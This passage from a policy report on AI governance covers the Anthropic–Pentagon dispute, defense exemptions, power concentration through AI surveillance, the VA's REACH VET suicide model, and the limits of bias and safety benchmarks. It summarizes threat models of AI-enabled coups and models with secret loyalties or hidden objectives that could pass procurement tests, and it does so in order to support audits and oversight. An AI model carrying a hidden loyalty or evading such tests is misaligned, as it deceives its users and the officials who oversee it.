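The public had no say in the terms and could not easily read them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with Anthropic and its three rivals.

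The courts ruled on whether the government had lawfully punished a supplier, and neither had to decide whether it should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon can keep using models from companies that accept all lawful uses.

### The exemptions for defense and intelligence

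The main AI rules in the United States and Europe largely leave these uses out. The 2024 White House budget office memo exempted national security systems, which US law defines to include systems for intelligence activities, for commanding military forces and for equipment integral to a weapon. The memo could cover a hiring tool at the Pentagon, but it did not cover a model that sorted intelligence for a strike. It also exempted intelligence agencies and excused the Pentagon from listing its individual AI uses in a public inventory.

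The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. The Act still covers a system that a company also sells for civilian or police work. The exclusion partly reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states.

In October 2024 the Biden White House issued separate rules for AI in national security, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It classed other uses as high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and work on chemical or biological materials that someone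 could turn into weapons.

The framework thus put a classic rights issue and safety issue under one heading, more than five months before the budget office merged its two categories. Agencies had to test high-impact uses, assess their risks, keep people in charge of them and list them each year. The definition of high-impact also included risks to democratic values, which comes closer to concentration of power than either of the budget office's labels. However, officials still had to classify each use separately, and a president can replace such a framework without congressional approval.

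### How power grows through lawful uses

Suppose a government wants to keep a file on each of a million critics. One agency buys phone location data, another reads public social media posts, and a third matches faces at demonstrations. Assume each program is legal, makes few mistakes and treats all racial groups alike. A rights reviewer might find no violation in any of them, and a safety reviewer would find that none could injure anyone, but neither would have to consider what one office could do with all three.

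AI also reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. If one analyst can follow 50 critics, the government needs 20,000 analysts to follow a million. If each analyst has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the program in a given year, the government should expect about 20 leaks a year. If AI does the reading and only 100 supervisors remain, the expected number at the same rate falls to 0.1 a year, or one leak every ten years. These numbers are invented and real people influence each other, but losing 19,900 possible objectors is a large change that no accuracy or bias test would detect.

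The same reasoning applies to weapons, where a change that improves safety can even increase the threat to rights. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that they are unreliable. A perfectly reliable force of armed drones would meet that objection, but it would also obey a leader who ordered it to fire on a crowd. Amodei partly recognized this when he added that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

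### Accounts from both research communities

The most detailed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that AI could remove that need. They describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government later relies on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than everyone else.

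Much of this forecast depends on AI that can replace soldiers and senior officials. In February 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, which is far from an automated army. The argument about needing fewer people is stronger for surveillance, because models already read and sort records.

Civil society groups raised a similar concern on rights grounds. The AI Now Institute argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that a chatbot's usefulness matters less than whether the unaccountable power of the company behind it is good for society. In the Anthropic case, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology sought to support the company in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Other groups that rarely campaign together also sought to support it, including former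 military service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

Treating unchecked power as the common root of both kinds of harm is one way to connect the two research communities. If nobody can challenge them, an agency can keep using a biased system and a company can release a dangerous model. This explains why both communities often propose remedies such as outside audits and appeals. But some harms have other causes. A sepsis alarm can miss patients because of poor data even when the hospital's staff are careful, and giving the staff less power would not help.

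Both sides in the Pentagon dispute argued against concentrated power. Amodei had warned in a January essay of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. Both had a point, because Anthropic's limits would have restrained the government, but voters hadn't chosen them and the company could have changed them for its own reasons. Forethought's account includes company leaders as well as heads of state among possible usurpers, so it doesn't support leaving such limits to a company.

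### Competition law, constitutional checks and elections

Democracies already have ways to restrain power, and AI regulators may be poorly suited to provide another. An official who could decide that a lawful government program gave the president too much power would also hold a great deal of power. On this view, competition authorities should deal with dominant companies, courts and legislatures should restrain the executive, and voters should remove leaders who abuse their position.

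The dispute gives this view some support. A judge with no special knowledge of AI used the First Amendment, which dates from 1791, to block a presidential order against an AI company. Congress could also ban warrantless purchases of Americans' data without defining AI, and unlike Anthropic's contract, that law would bind every agency and vendor.

These tools also have gaps. Competition law spreads power among companies, but having several suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to replace the one that imposed limits. Elections check the government only if voters know what it is doing, and much military and intelligence use of AI is secret. Courts usually hear a case only if the person suing can show an injury, and a person on a secret list may not know they are on it. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, citing in part the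 risk of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict".

Existing checks are also slow. Congress has known for years about government purchases of personal data, and Amodei noted that the practice had drawn opposition from both parties, yet it remained legal. Judges and legislators should still decide what a government may do, but technical audits could give them facts that they can't get now.

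### Hidden loyalties, override powers and logs

Auditors could test a model for a hidden loyalty, meaning a tendency to favor some person or group without telling its users. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

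That was one model with one hidden goal, but it bears directly on Pentagon procurement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. A model whose hidden loyalty appeared only during a disputed election could easily pass such a test. The government already fears a poisoned update, which amounts to fearing a hidden loyalty, so the Pentagon has a reason to demand training records from every vendor.

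An auditor could also check who can override a model's limits. If a military model normally refuses to compile files on Americans, the auditor would ask who can switch that refusal off, how many people must approve it, and whether they all answer to the same boss. Anthropic reportedly offered one such arrangement, exceptions by phone, which the Pentagon understandably disliked. A better arrangement might require approval from two officials in different agencies, with a later report to Congress.

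Logs of government use would show what happened afterward. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, already had a limited monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. An inspector general with security clearance could count how often officials asked about Americans and read a sample of the requests. US intelligence agencies have published yearly figures on searches for Americans' information in data collected under one foreign surveillance law, so such counts are possible even for secret work.

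Hardly anyone requires these checks. Developers that follow the EU code of practice can stop considering concentration of power after an initial review. California's SB 53 leaves out lawful federal activity and does not mention hidden loyalties. The 2024 national security framework required testing, human oversight and a yearly list of high-impact uses, but not a search for hidden loyalties. An agency could add all three checks to its next contract, but the agency would then decide whether to enforce them, unless Congress gave the logs and audit results to someone outside the agency.

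## What each set of rules requires to be tested

Governments mostly require or encourage impact assessments, bias tests, product performance tests and capability evaluations, rather than searches for hidden loyalties. A system can pass one test and fail another because each measures something different, and often a different party is responsible for it.

### Four methods and their thresholds

A product performance test measures how well a finished product does its job. The other three methods have come up in earlier cases.

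| Method | Who runs it | What they examine | Threshold | What stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment with consultation | The organization that will use the system | A use | A judgment that the benefits justify the risks | An official's refusal to approve the use |
| Bias test | The product's maker or the organization using it | A product or a use | A maximum gap between groups, which the law seldom gives as a number | A gap that breaks discrimination law or exceeds the tester's own limit |
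| Product performance test | The maker, sometimes with an outside reviewer | A product | A minimum level of performance for the intended purpose | A result below the minimum, or a regulator's refusal to clear the product |
| Capability evaluation | The model's developer or a government institute | A model | A level of dangerous ability, usually set by the developer | A result above that level, if safeguards can't make the risk acceptable |

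A product fails a performance test by doing too little, while a model fails a capability evaluation by being able to do too much.

In many cases the organization being judged also sets the threshold. A maker of hiring software in the EU chooses its own limits, and so does a developer that signs the EU code. Impact assessments are even less strict, because no finding in an Article 27 assessment automatically bars a public body from using a system. A US agency can also meet most of its minimum practices by completing the required work, whatever the result.

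### One suicide-risk model, four verdicts

In a hypothetical example, a hospital network uses a model to screen 10,000 patients for suicide risk, and 100 of them are truly at risk.

| | Truly at risk | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Group B | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| All patients | 100 | 82 | 18 | 82% |

If the safety floor is 80%, the model passes a product performance test, but its overall figure depends on who was in the trial. At a hospital where half of the at-risk patients belonged to group B, it would find only 70% of all at-risk patients and fail. Even a reviewer who cared only about safety would need the figures by group to predict how the model would do elsewhere.

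A bias test would compare the model's 50% detection rate for group B with its 90% rate for the other patients. Group B makes up a fifth of the at-risk patients but more than half of those the model missed. With only 20 at-risk patients in group B, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, but even 73% is well below 90%. The safety result is less certain, because finding 82 of 100 at-risk patients is consistent with a true rate of 73% to 89%, so the model may not meet the 80% floor. Whether the gap between groups would stop deployment depends on the limit the hospital set, and a hospital with no limit could record the gap and deploy the model anyway.

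An impact assessment might explain the gap. Suppose many patients in group B use community clinics whose notes never reach the hospital's records. Nurses or patients could point this out before anyone ran the model. But if the hospital consulted nobody from group B and copied the 82% into its assessment form, it would miss the problem.

A capability evaluation would not cover any of this. Software that only produces a risk score can't escape human control or help someone build a weapon, so the evaluator would have no concerns about a model that misses half of group B.

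The hospital could combine the performance and bias tests by requiring the model to find 80% of at-risk patients in every group. This model would fail, and so would one that found 50% in both groups. But if a group had only 20 at-risk patients, a model whose true rate was 85% would fail by chance about one time in six, because it would find fewer than 16 of them. Small groups therefore need larger trials, which cost more and take longer.

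### How Veterans Affairs tested REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide-risk model since 2017. Its program, REACH VET, scans patients' health records every month and picks out the 0.1% with the highest estimated risk, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). The original model used 61 variables, such as recent suicide attempts, prescriptions and emergency visits. Coordinators pass the names to clinicians, who review each veteran's care and get in touch.

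The model's designers judged it mainly by how much risk it concentrated in that top group, where the suicide rate was 30 times the average. That measure is sensible for deciding whom to call first, but it doesn't show how many people the model misses. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month 179 patients died by suicide, and the model missed 98.1% of them, with only three or four on the high-risk list.

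The list had roughly 6,300 places, enough for all 179, so its length was not the reason. The model did better when Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, but it still missed 85.5%.

REACH VET would fall far short of the invented hospital's 80% floor. But suicide is hard to predict, and a floor that high could rule out any model the VA might use. The department also needed to know whether contacting the people on the list helped them. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, the VA researcher John McCarthy summarizes an evaluation that compared patients on the list with similar patients from before the program began. Those in the program kept more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and made fewer recorded suicide attempts. Neither the evaluation nor a follow-up found a significant effect on deaths.

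Testing the model alone would have made the program look worse than it was, but the evaluation of the program could not show whether the model overlooked some groups more than others.

### What reporters found about sex and race

The Fuller Project's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reported that the VA's model counted being a white man as a sign of higher risk. It also gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. The designers had left out violence by a partner and military sexual trauma. About one in three women and one in 50 men report military sexual trauma when the VA screens them. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, said officials had considered sexual trauma but found that other variables predicted suicide better.

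The VA denied favoring men. A spokesperson said the model prioritized only the people at highest risk, although being male "does have a positive value", according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024).

Both accounts can be true. Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so a model that gives men extra weight may be accurate. That weight doesn't show whether the model misses a larger share of the women who die, which can only be checked by comparing its errors by sex. The VA told Nextgov/FCW that it had tested the model for fairness across groups, but it had refused to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans the model flagged without a formal records request. Harris and colleagues note that the original studies did not report accuracy for particular high-risk groups.

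Even with full access, a reliable comparison based on deaths could take many years. At the 2018 rate, the model correctly flagged about 41 patients a year who died by suicide, and few of them would have been women. Suicide attempts are more common, so a comparison based on attempts would take less time.

The VA introduced REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. It added military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and removed race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The designers used 650 predictors and records from more than 7 million veterans. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that the new model identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. The designers checked accuracy and bias on the same model, as the invented hospital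 should have done.

Removing race from the inputs would not have been enough by itself, because some of the new predictors describe the area where a veteran lives, which can stand in for race. If race did help predict risk, removing it could also make the model miss more people in the higher-risk groups. Checking for either problem requires looking at the model's error rates.

Adding variables may not be the best way to help an overlooked group. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* studied patients involved with the courts, jails or prisons, who have one of the highest suicide rates in the VA. It found that retraining the old model on these patients' records helped more than adding predictors about their legal troubles. The gain was about five more correctly identified patients a month, all from better prediction of attempts, not deaths.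 The same may not hold for women, but the VA could test whether it does.

### Why a bias test can't detect a dangerous model

With a general-purpose model, the gap is reversed. The model could answer every question on a test for social bias correctly and still be able to help someone make a nerve agent. A typical question in BBQ, a widely used test of this kind, describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something wrong, without giving enough information to tell. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of answering that it can't know.

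*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six public benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU code. The benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, of which 58,492 came from BBQ. None of the questions in the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

A model with a good bias score could even be more dangerous. Prandi and colleagues cite research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability. A more capable model may correctly respond that a BBQ question has no answer, and may also provide more information about pathogens.

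The finding of zero coverage applies only to those six benchmarks as of August 2025. Developers have other tests, many of them private. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists BBQ for biased language and a separate benchmark, WMDP, for hazardous knowledge. The company adds that "not many" public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks. A result on hazardous knowledge would reveal little about manipulation, which Google DeepMind had to study with thousands of human participants.

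### HUDERIA and other joint methods

The best-known attempt at a broader assessment is HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU. HUDERIA covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and both companies and public bodies can use it.

Users of the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method begin with a context-based risk analysis, for which the Council approved detailed materials in February 2026. They collect facts about a system's purpose, design and deployment to identify possible risks (*HUDERIA Model*, 2026). They then assess those risks and their effects, and write a plan to reduce or eliminate them (*HUDERIA*, 2024).

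For the invented hospital, the first step could reveal that the records of group B were incomplete, but someone would still have to run the model to measure the 90% and 50% figures. HUDERIA can give medical staff, engineers and lawyers the same set of facts, but it can't replace the performance test or the bias test. Filling in a description of a general-purpose model also wouldn't show whether the model could design a pathogen.

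HUDERIA's results so far are mostly about adoption. Ukraine ran a pilot that Queen Mary University of London calls successful, and in August 2025 the country's digital ministry added HUDERIA to its AI sandbox, a program in which companies develop systems with expert help. Smaller organizations may find HUDERIA hard to follow. A panel covered by Digital Watch suggested training, visual guides and shared libraries to help small companies and municipalities cope with complex AI assessments.

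None of this shows that HUDERIA catches more problems than an ordinary assessment. A better test would be to give two teams the same flawed system, have only one use HUDERIA, and see which finds more flaws.

Another reason to run rights and safety tests together is that safeguards can conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, cites recent studies in which training methods that improved one property consistently made others worse. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness, and improving safety reduced accuracy. A developer who tests for bias in March and adds a safety filter in April can't rely on the March result. Repeating both kinds of test after each major change would catch some of this damage without requiring new test methods.

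### How often developers report each kind of test

Developers report bias tests unevenly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The researchers scored the detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

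Part of that gap probably comes from the search method. The researchers searched for outside studies by subject, so the ones they found nearly always had something to score, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped. Developers' low scores are still informative, because many of the reports had little or nothing on subjects that a developer could have tested.

The average score for bias fell from 1.5 for models released in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Each quarter covers few models, so one careful or careless company can move the average. But interviews also support a decline. An employee of one for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay". The same person said companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product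 or "if regulation forces us".

Reuel and colleagues left out tests of dangerous capabilities, so their scores can't show whether developers report those tests more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. More than 90% had the technical sections, but safety-critical sections often appeared in fewer than half. The biggest companies reported more on safety. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 covered biological risk, cybersecurity and deception, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered risks from agents.

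Developers also rarely report results on standard public benchmarks for safety and fairness. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on general ability, but few do so for responsible AI. AI News reported that most entries in Stanford HAI's table of responsible AI benchmarks were empty, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the benchmarks. A company with a blank entry may have run a private test, but outsiders can't compare private tests between companies.

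Published scores are often hard to check too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the source left out at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the work. Where more than one organization had published a score for the same combination, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A regulator that required a score of at least 80% could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on whose test it accepted.

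That study's most quoted figure is that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. Most models have one score from outside the developer and nothing to compare it with. The developer was the only source in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks and 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents.

### The cases compared

The cases differ in both the category officials use and the unit they examine. In several, the rules require no test for the harm that caused the dispute.

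| Case | Category | Responsible body | Unit examined | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies' AI | Rights and safety labels in 2024; high-impact AI since 2025 | The agency using the system | A use | Impact assessment and testing before use; specific disparity tests dropped in 2025 | Correct the system or stop using it; appeals where appropriate |
| REACH VET | Rights and safety | Veterans Affairs | A model and the program around it | Accuracy, errors by group and effects on patients | New version of the model in 2025 |
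| High-risk AI in the EU | Rights and safety in one law | The provider, then a market surveillance authority | A product, and its use by public bodies and some others | Provider's own tests; Article 27 assessment for some users | Correction, withdrawal or a fine |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Mainly frontier safety | AI Office | A model | Evaluations for four named risks, and others the developer identifies | Safeguards, restriction, recall or a fine |
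| UK AI Security Institute | Security | The institute, without enforcement powers | A model, often before release | Capability evaluations and tests of safeguards | Advice to the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier safety | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | A model and its developer's safety plan | Developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
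| California's automated-decision rules | Rights | Privacy agency and Civil Rights Department | A use | Privacy risk assessment; no compulsory bias test | Opt-out or appeal; discrimination lawsuits |
| Character.AI | Manipulation | Courts, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | A product and its effects on users | No required test for dependence | Settlements and a ban on open-ended chats for minors |
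| Medicare portal breach | Loss of control | Split between privacy, cyber and AI safety bodies | An agent's actions | OpenAI's review of its old logs | Late notice, an apology and a government review |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Concentration of power | No regulator; courts reviewed the blacklisting | A contract | No required test for surveillance or hidden loyalties | Court rulings on the blacklisting, not on the uses |
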